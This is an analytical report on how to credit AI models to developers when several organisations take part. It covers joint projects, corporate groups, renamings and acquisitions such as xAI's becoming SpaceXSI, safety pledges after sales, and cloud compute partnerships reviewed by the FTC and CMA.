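Cursor admits that an old copy of its own code got into the training data by accident, which gave Grok 4.5 an unfair advantage on Cursor's in-house test. The admission is hard to dismiss as publicity, since a company would have little reason to invent it. It confirms that Cursor's material went into the model, though it doesn't show who ran the training. ZenML's *Scaling Model Training Through Recursive Self-Improvement and Agent-Driven Research Automation* (2026) goes further and describes Cursor as having moved from adapting other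 developers' models to full pretraining on Colossus, but it is a software vendor's summary of Cursor's methods and adds little independent support.

#### Is "joint" the right label?

Cursor's claim to be a developer rests on choosing the data mix and setting the problems for reinforcement learning, which are parts of design and training. Only Cursor describes that work in any detail. If it had only supplied data, it would be a supplier like Scale AI, not a developer.

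Both companies also had reasons to exaggerate. Cursor wanted a reputation as a serious laboratory, and SpaceX was about to spend $60 billion on Cursor. "Joint" is still probably correct, because SpaceX used the word "jointly", SpaceXAI named Cursor in the first sentence of the card, and neither company has published anything that directly contradicts the other's account.

Crediting both SpaceXAI and Cursor with Grok 4.5 doesn't imply that they did equal amounts of the work. SpaceXAI supplied the machines, named the model and set the terms of use, and it very likely did much of the pretraining. *SpaceXAI and Cursor's first joint AI model could ship today* (Constantin, 2026) called Grok 4.5 "a model with two parents", which is fair as long as it isn't read as a claim about how much each company contributed.

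### Research consortia

BLOOM, a language model from 2022, came from BigScience, a year-long research workshop. The company Hugging Face coordinated the workshop, and more than a thousand people joined it. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues describe the model in *BLOOM: A 176B-Parameter Open-Access Multilingual Language Model*. It covers 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. The French state granted the computing time for training, which took about three and a half months on 384 chips of Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer.

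BLOOM's engineers combined Megatron and DeepSpeed, the software also used to train Megatron-Turing NLG. Nvidia and Microsoft supplied these important tools and their engineers helped with them, yet people don't usually call either company BLOOM's developer. For Megatron-Turing NLG, the two companies had also decided what to build and trained the model. Supplying even an essential tool seems too little to make an organisation a developer.

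BLOOM's paper has the best contribution statement of those discussed here. It sorts the authors under headings such as data, architecture, engineering and evaluation, and many appear under several. It separately lists major contributors, without whom the model would not have existed or who gave more than a fifth of their time to BigScience. Their order is random, except that the organisers put Le Scao first.

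All of this is about people, but a dataset of developers has to list organisations. To estimate Hugging Face's part, a reader would have to match hundreds of names to employers and decide how to count volunteers. If a bank's data scientist spent her weekends on BLOOM, few people would credit the bank. The model card says that the collaborators were either volunteers or had an agreement with their employer, but it doesn't identify the volunteers.

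The model card names BigScience as the developer, which is the natural answer, but BigScience was never incorporated. It has no headquarters, and now that the workshop is over, nobody can send it a safety questionnaire. EU law has its own rule for consortia, which may give a different name from the one on the card.

Apertus is easier to attribute because permanent institutions made it. Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, released it in September 2025 with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). It has versions with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, and its training data covers more than 1,000 languages. The team trained it on Alps, the centre's public supercomputer, and published the weights, the training code and the means of reconstructing the data. *Apertus: Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues,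 2025) is the technical report.

That openness lets outsiders check what went into the model in more detail than they can for Grok 4.5. It is less helpful for working out who did what, because records of code changes show who submitted each change, but not who thought of it or who spent a year seeking funding.

Splitting credit equally among the three names, EPFL, ETH Zurich and CSCS, favours ETH Zurich, because CSCS is one of its units. If a statistician gives each name a third of the credit and then adds CSCS's share to ETH Zurich's, ETH Zurich gets two thirds and EPFL one third. If the statistician merges CSCS into ETH Zurich before splitting the credit, each university gets half.

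### Commissioned models

When a customer orders a model, the contract is the best evidence of who did what, and outsiders rarely see it. For Heron, the licence and the release page would name Halden, the customer. Tarn, the contractor, might not appear in any public document unless its engineers published a paper.

A commissioned model tends to become public knowledge when the company hired to build it wants the publicity. In 2024 OpenAI described a custom model it had trained on American case law for Harvey, a start-up that sells AI tools to lawyers. OpenAI started from its own technology, added about 10 billion tokens of legal text, and used lawyers' feedback in the later stages of training. Harvey contributed the problem and a good deal of legal expertise. Most engineers would call OpenAI the developer, though a law firm using the product could easily have thought it was Harvey.

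OpenAI is famous enough that a customer gains by mentioning it. But a small contractor may have to sign a confidentiality clause, and a database will then credit the customer with a model it couldn't have made. There is no good way to estimate how often this happens. Most of the errors give the customer too much credit, since it has little reason to hide its own name on a product it sells.

### Papers with mixed affiliations

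Stable Diffusion, which produces images from written descriptions, began as academic research. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues presented the method at a conference in 2022, in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*. Earlier models usually turned random noise into a picture step by step, working on every pixel. The researchers saved a great deal of computing by training their model on much smaller, compressed versions of the pictures and expanding the result at the end. Four of the five researchers belonged to a university group that had moved from Heidelberg to Munich. The fifth, Patrick Esser, worked at Runway, a company that makes video software.

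Robin Rombach and Esser then led the training of a larger version. Stability AI, a London start-up, donated the compute, and the non-profit group LAION provided the images and captions. Stability AI announced the model as Stable Diffusion in August 2022 and credited Rombach and Esser with leading the work. But the name resembled the company's, and many people came to think of the model as Stability AI's.

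The disagreement became public that October, when Runway published version 1.5 on Hugging Face. Stability AI asked Hugging Face to take it down, calling the release a leak of its intellectual property. Runway's chief executive, Cristóbal Valenzuela, replied publicly that Esser and Rombach had developed the model and that the licence permitted the release. He thanked Stability AI for donating the compute. Stability AI withdrew its request.

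The documents mostly support Valenzuela. The model card for the first version names Rombach and Esser as the developers, and the licence's copyright line names them "and contributors". Neither document names Stability AI as the developer. But the donation was large, and without it or a similar one from someone else, the researchers would still have had a good method but a much weaker model.

The paper alone would have misled a statistician in a different way, because it predates the large training run and so omits Stability AI and LAION. Affiliations also go out of date. Rombach, Esser and some of their co-authors later worked for Stability AI, so anyone who looked up their employer a year or two afterwards could have credited the paper to a company that had only paid for the large training run.

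### Three ways to give credit

A compiler can credit every partner named on the release, only the organisation that led the project, or each partner for the role that the documents support.

| Model | Every named partner | Lead only | Documented role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft, Nvidia | No clear lead | Both for software and training; Nvidia for computers |
| BLOOM | BigScience, Hugging Face, French public bodies | BigScience, or Hugging Face as coordinator | BigScience's members for design and training; the French state for computers |
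| Stable Diffusion | The Munich group, Runway, Stability AI, LAION | Disputed | The Munich group and Runway for design and training; Stability AI for computers; LAION for data |
| Apertus | EPFL, ETH Zurich, CSCS | No single lead | The universities for design and training; CSCS for computers |
| Grok 4.5 | SpaceXAI, Cursor | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI for computers and training; Cursor for data and, by its own account, training |

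**Crediting every named partner** takes the least work, and two people applying this rule will usually get the same answer. But the partners decide whose names go on a release, so a firm may be listed just for lending its brand. Defenders can reply that being listed means only that an organisation took part, and that readers can ignore a partner they think doesn't belong but can't restore a name the compiler left out. This reply works for a database but works badly for a league table, where every listed organisation gets a point.

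Crediting only the lead organisation suits a safety evaluator who needs one organisation to grade, or a journalist with space for one name. But partners often disagree about which of them led, and Megatron-Turing NLG may not have had a lead. The rule could include a test fixed in advance, for example that the lead is whichever organisation could have stopped the release. For Grok 4.5 that is probably SpaceXAI, though Constantin reports, from an account of an internal memo, that "the companies" had delayed the launch earlier that week, so Cursor may have had a say. The test fails for Stable Diffusion, because Stability AI tried to stop the release of version 1.5 and couldn't.

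Crediting each organisation for its documented role stays closest to what happened, and it can recognise a donor of compute without calling it a developer. The weakness is that the partners write the documents themselves. Cursor published several paragraphs on reinforcement learning and SpaceXAI published half a sentence, so Cursor gets the credit for that stage partly because it wrote more. The best answer is to record who described each role, and to leave a role blank when nobody has described it. Many scientific journals already ask authors to choose from a standard list of fourteen contributor roles, called CRediT, so the idea is practical when the people involved cooperate, though companies with trade secrets often won't.

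Crediting by role is the best of the three for any model that people are likely to argue about, but it takes hours of reading per model, which is impractical for every entry in a database of thousands. For the rest, listing every named partner is a sensible default, as long as nobody treats the list as a measure of who did the most. The entry can also mark a lead where the partners agree on one. For Grok 4.5, a careful entry would list SpaceXAI and Cursor as separate companies on 8 July 2026, mark SpaceXAI as the probable lead, and record Cursor's share of the pretraining as unknown.

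## Which company in a corporate group is the developer, and what if it is sold or renamed?

Five weeks after the release of Grok 4.5, the two companies behind it had the same owner. By December 2026, SpaceXAI had become SpaceXSI and the Cursor product had become Grok Build, so neither name on the release was still in use. Anyone adding the model to a database now has to decide whether to name the two companies or their parent, SpaceX, and whether to use the names from the time of release or the later ones.

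### Five levels of a corporate group

AlphaFold 2 is a model that predicts the shapes of proteins. DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, published the paper on it in 2021. The question of who developed the model has five defensible answers.

| Level | AlphaFold 2 in 2021 | What a record at this level hides |
|---|---|---|
| Team | The AlphaFold researchers | Who paid them and who could have stopped the release |
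| Brand | DeepMind | Which company signs the contracts |
| Legal entity | DeepMind Technologies Limited, a British company | Contributors whom other companies in the group employ |
| Parent | Alphabet, also Google's parent | Which of its many businesses did the work |
| Ultimate controller | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who together held just over half of Alphabet's votes | Everyone who worked on the model |

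The team is closest to the work, but teams break up and have no legal address. The public knows the brand, but several companies can share one. A legal entity is a company or other body that can own property, make contracts and be sued. It is the most precise level, though a group may employ its researchers through one entity, hold its patents in another and sell through a third. DeepMind's British company, for example, has earned most of its income by doing research for other Alphabet companies, so on paper it looks like a contractor.

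The same name can also refer to either a single company or its whole group. SpaceX's *Agreement and Plan of Merger and Reorganization* (2026), the contract for its purchase of Elon Musk's company xAI, uses "SpaceX" for a single Texas corporation. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, uses the name to include its consolidated subsidiaries, whose accounts it combines with its own. SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026), for European buyers, avoids this ambiguity by using "SpaceX Group" for the whole group. So "SpaceX develops Grok" is true if "SpaceX" means the group, but doubtful if it means only the Texas corporation.

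Reporters also confuse companies with the businesses they own. Constellation Research wrote in July that "SpaceX recently became SpaceXAI", but only SpaceX's AI business had changed its name.

### Google Brain, DeepMind, Google and Alphabet

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Google Brain began the following year as a research project inside Google. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 and then owned two large AI laboratories, which often worked on similar problems. In 2015 Google reorganised under a new parent, Alphabet, and DeepMind became a sister company of Google. Alphabet merged Brain and DeepMind in April 2023 to form Google DeepMind, with Hassabis in charge.

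The name "Google DeepMind" is older than that merger. The London researchers used it in their 2016 paper on AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, then dropped "Google" from their papers for several years. Sorting models by exact label would therefore group AlphaGo with Gemini, the merged laboratory's main family of models, and separate it from AlphaFold 2, even though AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2 came from the same London laboratory. Gemini came from the merged organisation, which also includes Google Brain.

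Epoch AI avoids some of this confusion for older models by keeping Brain and DeepMind separate from Google, but this credits the company twice for some work. The 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind most of today's language models, had authors from Google Brain, Google Research and the University of Toronto, so a full count using Epoch AI's labels could give Google two of the three credits.

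#### Is DeepMind British or American?

DeepMind was an independent British company when it released its first well-known model, a program that learned to play Atari games from the images on the screen. It published the paper in December 2013, a few weeks before Google bought the company. When a longer version appeared in *Nature* in 2015, DeepMind had an American parent, but the team was largely the same and worked in the same city.

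The country assigned to AlphaFold 2 depends on whether the developer is taken to be the subsidiary, which was British, or its parent, which was American. Nearly all of the paper's authors gave a London address, but one worked at Seoul National University, so a strict reading of Stanford HAI's single-author rule would make the model South Korean as well. Few people would accept that result, which is a good reason to distrust the rule when a paper has dozens of authors.

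AlphaFold 2 can fairly be described as British research by an American-owned company. That description would not fit Gemini, because the merged laboratory has large teams in both countries and smaller ones elsewhere, and outsiders can't tell how much each contributed. A British minister who wants to know where skilled researchers work should count London's share of the staff. Someone asking which country's companies control the best models should count Gemini as American. A dataset with a single column for country makes it easy to use the answer to one of these questions for the other by mistake.

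### Alibaba and Ant Group

Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, started the payment service Alipay in 2004. Alipay later moved to a separate company controlled by Jack Ma, an Alibaba co-founder, which became Ant Group. Alibaba took a 33 per cent stake in Ant in 2019. Ma controlled more than half of Ant's votes until January 2023, when a reorganisation cut his share to about 6 per cent and, by Ant's own account, left it with no controlling shareholder.

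Alibaba's main family of large models is Qwen, and Ant's is Ling. Ant doesn't seem to meet the strict definition of an Alibaba affiliate, since Alibaba's one-third stake doesn't give it control. Journalists often call Ant an affiliate anyway, which is reasonable in everyday English given the companies' history. Datasets that aim to track control are right to list the two separately.

In Stanford HAI's ranking for 2025, adding Ant's one notable model to Alibaba's 11 would bring Alibaba level with Google. Someone studying who profits from AI might instead give Alibaba a third of the credit for Ant's model, for a total of about 11.3.

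A separate label in Epoch AI's data does not always mean a separate company. Ant and Google Brain each have their own label. Ant is a separate company that Alibaba partly owns, while Brain was wholly owned by Google and was never a company itself.

### Owners who don't control, and controllers who don't own much

Attributing a model to the developer's parent company works when one company holds most of the developer's shares and votes. This isn't the case for two of the leading American developers.

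OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit organisation. It announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019, a month before it announced the profit-making arm that has developed its later models. The brand has stayed the same, so a list that names "OpenAI" as the developer of every model does not show the move from a charity to a company. In October 2025 the profit-making side became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as the shareholders' profits. At that point the non-profit OpenAI Foundation held about 26 per cent of the shares, Microsoft held about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held the rest.

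Microsoft had slightly more shares than the Foundation, but the Foundation has the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. A rule based on the largest shareholding would have led to Microsoft, and one based on control would have led to the Foundation. Critics can fairly object that the Foundation may not exercise its control independently in practice, since most of the same people sat on both boards at the time of the restructuring, but its legal power over the board is not in doubt.

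Anthropic divides control between its seven co-founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust can elect a majority of the board, according to the company's filing to go public, dated 26 October 2026. The trustees can't directly own shares in the company. The co-founders have 50.1 per cent of the votes on nearly everything else that shareholders vote on, through one special share that a company of theirs holds.

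Each founder has promised to give away 80 per cent of their shares, but this wouldn't reduce their voting power. In a few years they could own a small share of Anthropic and still win most shareholder votes. Their control lapses if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. The Trust's power has no expiry date, though the company's rules allow it to be amended. A database with one field for "ultimate controller" could list only the Trust or the founders, and either entry would be misleading.

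SpaceX is much simpler. According to SpaceX, Musk would hold about 82.4 per cent of the votes after the share sale and could decide anything that needs shareholders' approval. Tesla, the car company that Musk also runs, invested $2 billion in xAI shortly before SpaceX bought xAI. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Tesla's shareholders now own preferred stock in a subsidiary of SpaceX. That gives them a financial interest in Grok but no obvious say over it.

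Who controls a developer doesn't change who trained its models. The OpenAI Foundation didn't train GPT-5, and Anthropic's trustees didn't train Claude. Control belongs in a separate entry, which is most useful for finding out who could have ordered the developer to stop.

### How xAI became SpaceXSI

Musk founded xAI in 2023 and it released its first model, Grok-1, that November. The main changes since then have come quickly.

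- 28 March 2025: xAI bought X, the social network formerly called Twitter, which Musk already owned. Fortune put the price at $33 billion, paid entirely in shares.
- 2 February 2026: SpaceX bought xAI, two days after the date on their merger agreement. Tamsut (2026), in *Elon Musk-owned SpaceX acquires his xAI*, described Musk as the owner of both companies.
- 16 June 2026: SpaceX agreed to buy Anysphere, the company behind Cursor. It told regulators that Cursor would become a wholly owned subsidiary, according to Daily Sabah's *Fresh off IPO, SpaceX to buy AI coding platform Cursor for $60B* (2026).
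- 6 July 2026: xAI took the name SpaceXAI, as Moon (2026), in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*, reported the next morning.
- 14 August 2026: SpaceX completed the purchase of Cursor, which Cursor (2026) announced the same day.
- 4 October 2026: Musk said that SpaceXAI would become SpaceXSI. Chu (2026), in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*, linked the change to President Trump's call for people to use the term "Super Intelligence".
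- 30 November 2026: SpaceXSI renamed Cursor as Grok Build. Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, noted that it kept the software that had made Cursor popular.

The purchases changed who owned a company, but the name changes in July, October and November did not. An outsider cannot tell from the name changes who builds the models.

A company's legal entity can survive after its brand is dropped. In July, *马斯克AI公司更名，正式变为SpaceXAI* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, relayed a Business Insider report that xAI no longer existed. It added that Musk had said in May that xAI would stop being a separate company. But SpaceX's June filing still included a legal entity called X.AI Holdings LLC, the successor to X.AI Holdings Corp. Cursor's brand, team and legal entity were also separated within four months of its purchase. *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It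 Grok Build* (Ehsan, 2026) explained that Anysphere survives as a subsidiary, while Cursor's team now works inside SpaceXSI.

SpaceXSI also reused the name Grok Build, which already belonged to a coding tool that ran in a terminal, a text-only window for typing commands. Constellation Research listed that tool and Cursor as separate places to use Grok 4.5. The older tool is now a companion to the renamed one, so "available in Grok Build" refers to different products in articles from July and December.

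### Developer at release, or current owner?

There are two simple rules for deciding which company to credit. The "developer at release" rule credits the company that was the developer when the model came out, even if that company is later sold. The "current owner" rule credits whoever owns the developer today.

| Model | Release | Developer at release | Current owner, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
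| Grok-1 | November 2023 | xAI | SpaceX |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | xAI | SpaceX |
| Composer, Cursor's first model of that name | October 2025 | Cursor | SpaceX |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | SpaceXAI and Cursor | SpaceX |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | SpaceXAI and, by its own account, Cursor | SpaceX |

Grok 4.6 came out two days before SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) credited SpaceXAI alone, whereas Cursor wrote that "we" had released it and called it an early look at what the companies could build together. The two-day gap made no difference to the engineering, but it determines whether Cursor is recorded as an independent partner or as part of the SpaceX group.

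For these five models, full counting at release gives the xAI laboratory four credits across its two names and Cursor three. The current-owner rule gives SpaceX five. If a compiler mistakenly treated xAI and SpaceXAI as different developers when counting at release, each would get two credits and Cursor would come first with three. The release rule therefore also needs to specify that a change of name alone doesn't create a new developer.

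#### Grok-1 and Composer

The current-owner rule credits SpaceX with developing a large language model in 2023. SpaceX was then a rocket and satellite company with a different set of shareholders, and xAI's engineers built the model. Under the same rule, a chart of developers in 2023 would have changed in February 2026, although nobody had learned anything new about 2023.

Composer is a clearer case. Grok-1 and SpaceX at least had Musk in common, but in October 2025 Cursor was still six months away from an announced partnership with SpaceX. Crediting SpaceX with Composer would suggest that SpaceX was good at building coding models in 2025. It would be more accurate to say that SpaceX lacked that skill and later bought Cursor, which had it.

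A weakness of the release rule is that the old name may be of little use to someone with a complaint. For example, a person who finds a dangerous flaw in Composer needs to reach SpaceXSI, where Cursor's team now works. The current owner may not be able to do much either. xAI published Grok-1's weights in March 2024, and SpaceX cannot recall the copies.

Some people have good reason to care about the owner. OpenAI had worked with Cursor for nearly four years, but about two weeks after Cursor's change of ownership was completed, it said it would stop supplying its models to Cursor, citing earlier contract disputes with Musk's companies. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that OpenAI let its 12 November deadline pass and announced a new agreement on 2 December.

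#### What accountants do

SpaceX's accounts follow both rules. Its June filing recast the figures for earlier years to include xAI and X, as if they had already been in the group. SpaceX's stated reason was that the companies were "under common control", since Musk controlled all of them. He did not control Cursor until August, so SpaceX's figures exclude Cursor's earlier sales. Ehsan reports that Cursor added $608 million in revenue between the closing date and 30 September.

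A dataset that copied this method would credit Grok-1 to SpaceX and Composer to Cursor. The method makes sense for investors, who want to compare this year's group with last year's. It would be a strange way to record who built a model, because it depends on whether the same man controlled both companies rather than on the work their engineers did.

Anyone who uses the term "current owner" also has to specify what is owned. If a Norwegian bank bought Tarn, the start-up that trained Heron, the bank would own the developer, but Halden would still own the model. Someone asking who can license Heron needs Halden's name, not the bank's.

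The developer at release is the better default for any count or history, because it records a past event and so doesn't go out of date. The record should also list the current owner, with a date, for people who need to contact somebody or assign responsibility. Keeping both takes more work, since someone has to notice each sale, but a sale of this size is usually widely reported in the industry.

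### When the staff leave and the company stays

Both rules assume that a model's makers stay with the company or are sold along with it. Inflection AI is a counterexample. After leaving DeepMind and Google, Mustafa Suleyman started it in 2022 with Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman. By March 2024 it had built a chatbot called Pi and a series of large models, the latest of which was Inflection-2.5, released on 7 March.

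Twelve days later Microsoft announced that Suleyman and Simonyan were joining it to run a new division, Microsoft AI. Most of Inflection's roughly 70 employees went with them. Microsoft reportedly paid about $650 million, mostly for a licence to use Inflection's models, but it didn't buy the company. Inflection continued under a new chief executive and turned to selling AI to businesses.

Inflection is the developer of Inflection-2.5 under the developer-at-release rule. The current-owner rule led to the same answer even after most of the people who understood the model moved to Microsoft, which also had the right to use it, because nobody had bought Inflection. But an evaluator who wrote to Inflection in April 2024 with a technical question about the model's training might have found nobody there who could answer.

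In September 2024 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team, together with the licence and know-how it gained, counted as a merger under British law. The authority then cleared the merger because it saw no serious threat to competition. The decision was about market power and didn't make Microsoft the developer of Inflection-2.5, but it does support recording a large move of staff in a developer's history, just as a purchase would be recorded.

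Credit for the old models should stay with Inflection despite the staff move to Microsoft. There is a case for letting credit follow the people, since they hold most of the skill, but researchers change jobs all the time. If credit moved with them, the Transformer would now be credited to a dozen companies, and nobody could say which departures were large enough to count. The move matters much more for predicting what Microsoft and Inflection could each build next.

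### Safety promises and grades

Counting models wrongly does little harm. It is more serious if a company's promises disappear when someone buys it.

Three lists of AI companies name them at different levels of the corporate group. The first is the 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to assess the severe risks of their most capable models, to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. The second is the signatories of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, which companies can sign voluntarily to show that they comply with parts of the AI Act. The third is the companies graded in the AI Safety Index by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of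 advanced AI.

| List | Google | Alibaba | Musk's AI business | Inflection | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Google / Google DeepMind | Absent | xAI | Inflection AI | Absent |
| EU code, signatories in August 2025 | Google | Absent | xAI, for the safety and security chapter only | Absent | Absent |
| AI Safety Index, December 2025 | Google DeepMind | Alibaba Cloud | xAI | Absent | Absent |

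The index graded a laboratory at Google and the cloud business at Alibaba, but it graded Meta as a whole company. That may be the right choice in each case, because those are the units that build the models. However, someone compiling another table can't simply list the grade for "Google DeepMind" as a grade for Alphabet.

#### Who has to keep xAI's promises?

xAI signed the Seoul commitments as an independent company and published a risk management framework in August 2025. Six months later it belonged to SpaceX, which had signed nothing under its own name. The commitments are a short political text with no provision for mergers. A company that buys another normally takes over its debts and contracts along with it, but a voluntary pledge isn't a contract that anyone could easily enforce.

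When a company changes hands, the more sensible reading is that such promises follow the activity they cover. A merger would be an easy way out of them if they lapsed. If they instead bound the whole group, a buyer could commit all of its businesses by acquiring one small signatory, even if its own board had never discussed the promise. SpaceX, through SpaceXSI, now decides how to train and release the Grok models, so it should keep the promises xAI made about them. This is a judgement about what is fair, and SpaceX could settle the matter by publicly confirming the commitments in its own name.

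Cursor is a harder case. It didn't sign in Seoul, and nobody would have expected it to in 2024, when it was a small company that mostly relied on other developers' models. Its team now builds models inside the business that inherited xAI's promise. A new Composer model from that team should fall under the promise if it is capable enough, but the October 2025 Composer shouldn't, because neither Cursor nor its owners had made any promise about it when it was released.

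Inflection was one of the 16 companies that signed the commitments in May 2024, two months after most of its staff had left for Microsoft. It had therefore lost most of the people who could have built a model for the commitments to cover. Microsoft also signed, so the team's new work was covered anyway. If the team had joined a company that hadn't signed, the list of signatories would have been the same but would have covered less of the actual development.

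#### What happens to a grade

The index gave xAI a D in December 2025. Its reviewers considered 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks, governance and how much the company shares with the public. Some of that evidence still applies after a purchase, such as the test results for Grok 4. Other evidence needs checking again, such as whether staff can still report safety concerns under the same policy. The governance evidence is out of date, since xAI no longer has its own shareholders or an independent board.

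The D is xAI's grade from December 2025. A table published after February 2026 can keep it, with that date and a note about the change of owner, until somebody grades the new organisation. It would be wrong to drop the grade because the name xAI has gone, or to print it beside SpaceX as though reviewers had examined SpaceX.

Evaluators could also ask a developer in advance what its safety policy requires if another company buys it or most of its researchers leave. A company that has thought about this can answer in a paragraph. It might, for example, make any sale conditional on the buyer accepting the policy. For a small laboratory with a valuable team, that answer may be more useful than a promise about models it will never build on its own.

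## Does supplying the computers make a company a developer?

A company can depend heavily on a model without buying the developer or training anything itself. OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in revenue in the three months to September 2026, about 11 per cent of Microsoft's total (Bishop, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*, 2026). Microsoft supplied the computers for GPT-4, owns about 27 per cent of OpenAI and sells OpenAI's models to its customers, yet few people would call it GPT-4's developer.

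The two companies have a compute partnership, a long-term deal in which one company supplies computing capacity to a developer, often along with investment and help with sales. Some terms of such a deal affect only what a model costs or where customers can buy it, while others let the supplier learn how the developer works or even take part in its work.

### The terms and what they affect

The most detailed public account of these deals is *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to answer questions and hand over documents about the Microsoft–OpenAI, Amazon–Anthropic and Google–Anthropic partnerships. It did so under Section 6(b), which lets it study an industry without accusing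 anyone of breaking the law. The companies supplied information until September 2024. According to press reports that the staff collected, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI by the time the report was published, while Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic and Google $2.55 billion.

| Term | What the supplier gets | What it can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Rented capacity | Payment | The cost and speed of training |
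| Investment repaid as cloud spending | Shares and a committed customer | Cost, and the choice of supplier |
| Chips designed together | A chip that suits a leading developer | Which model designs are cheap to train |
| Rights to the technology | Weights, code or research methods | Mostly the supplier's own later models |
| Exclusive or shared sales | New models first, or as early as anyone | Distribution, and sometimes the release date |
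| A say in governance | Advice, advance notice or a board seat | Potentially anything, depending on the votes |

Under the simplest term, the developer rents chips and usually gets a discount for committing in advance. Some partners' discounts were much larger than certain advertised ones, though the FTC staff couldn't compare them with what other big customers had negotiated privately. A low price lets a developer train a larger model, but the developer still decides what that model will be. The supplier can stop the work by refusing to provide the machines, but having that power doesn't mean it helped develop the model.

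The second term can reduce what Gantry, the invented cloud company behind Heron, really pays for its shares in Tarn. Suppose Gantry paid $50 million for its fifth of Tarn, and Tarn promised to spend $40 million of that on Gantry's machines. If the computing costs Gantry $25 million to provide, Gantry has really paid $35 million for its shares, which is the $10 million that Tarn keeps plus the $25 million for computing. Gantry saves this money only if the machines would otherwise have stood idle. If another customer would have paid $40 million for the same capacity, the shares have cost Gantry the full $50 million.

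The FTC staff call this circular spending. They found that the cloud companies connected the investment and the cloud contract in their internal documents, although one company had said publicly that separate teams negotiated them. Circular spending can easily cause errors in a record of who funded a model. A careless compiler might credit Gantry with $50 million in funding and another $40 million in computing, when Tarn paid for the computing with Gantry's own money.

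A supplier that co-designs chips with a developer is more closely involved in the model's development than one that only supplies computers. Anthropic's engineers have worked with Amazon's chip designers on Trainium, Amazon's AI chip, and have written some of the low-level software that runs on it. The developer influences the chip at least as much as the supplier influences the model. But a chip with little memory or slow connections makes some model designs expensive, so its designers still narrow the developer's choices. This effect is strongest when the developer has no other chips to use.

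The FTC staff found that several of the partnerships gave the cloud company access to models, source code or training methods, sometimes with permission to test them or sell products based on them. One cloud company described its partnership as a "bridge" until it could build competitive models itself. At least one deal also let employees work inside the partner company and develop products with its staff. One of the companies called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on technology.

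The sales terms were mainly about equal treatment. At least one developer could not release a new model before putting it on its partner's cloud, and could not keep a substantially better version for its own customers. These terms covered distribution, but they could delay a release if the cloud company wasn't ready.

Influence over governance varied most. Microsoft had a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024. At least one partnership let the cloud company's executives advise the developer, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. Such advice may have no effect, but a company with enough board votes could stop a model altogether.

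Embedding engineers is the only one of these terms that could make the supplier a joint developer in the ordinary sense, and only if the engineers helped to design or train a particular model. An engineer who chooses the training data is helping to develop the model, but spending a year improving the connections between chips, though important, is a service to a cloud company's customer.

The FTC study doesn't establish whether anyone did that, because the staff removed or combined details to protect trade secrets. Much of the evidence refers to "at least one partnership", so a reader can't tell whether the embedded engineers worked for Microsoft, Amazon or Google, or on which models. The staff also warn that their work is not a formal legal or economic analysis, and that its findings may not apply to other partnerships.

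The study's official standing is uncertain too. Ferguson (2025) disagreed with part of it in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* on the day of its release, and he became the FTC's chairman three days later. That August, the law firm Troutman's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) still called the study's significance uncertain. The study's factual account remains valuable because nobody else has published evidence from inside all five companies.

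### Influence and control in British law

The FTC described the partnerships without ruling on them. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had to decide whether each one counted as a merger, which meant saying how much power the supplier had.

Macfarlanes' *Open and shut lessons from the CMA's Microsoft OpenAI merger inquiry* sets out the three levels of control that British law recognises. The lowest, material influence, is the ability to affect another company's commercial policy, for example through a large minority stake or a board seat. De facto control means deciding that policy in practice without a majority of the votes. Legal control normally requires a majority. A company that moves up a level can trigger a merger review even if it buys no more shares.

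| Partnership | Decision | Material influence? | Why the CMA took no further action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–Mistral | May 2024 | No | Microsoft's influence was too weak |
| Amazon–Anthropic | September 2024 | Left undecided | Anthropic's British business was too small |
| Google–Anthropic | November 2024 | No | Google's influence was too weak |
| Microsoft–OpenAI | March 2025 | Yes, since 2019 | Microsoft had not moved up to de facto control |

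The CMA found no merger in these cases, for several different reasons. Microsoft's investment amounted to less than 1 per cent of Mistral. According to the law firm Weil, the CMA still used that case to set out how it would judge whether contracts alone could give a supplier influence. Google had no voting shares in Anthropic, and Anthropic could also buy computing from Amazon.

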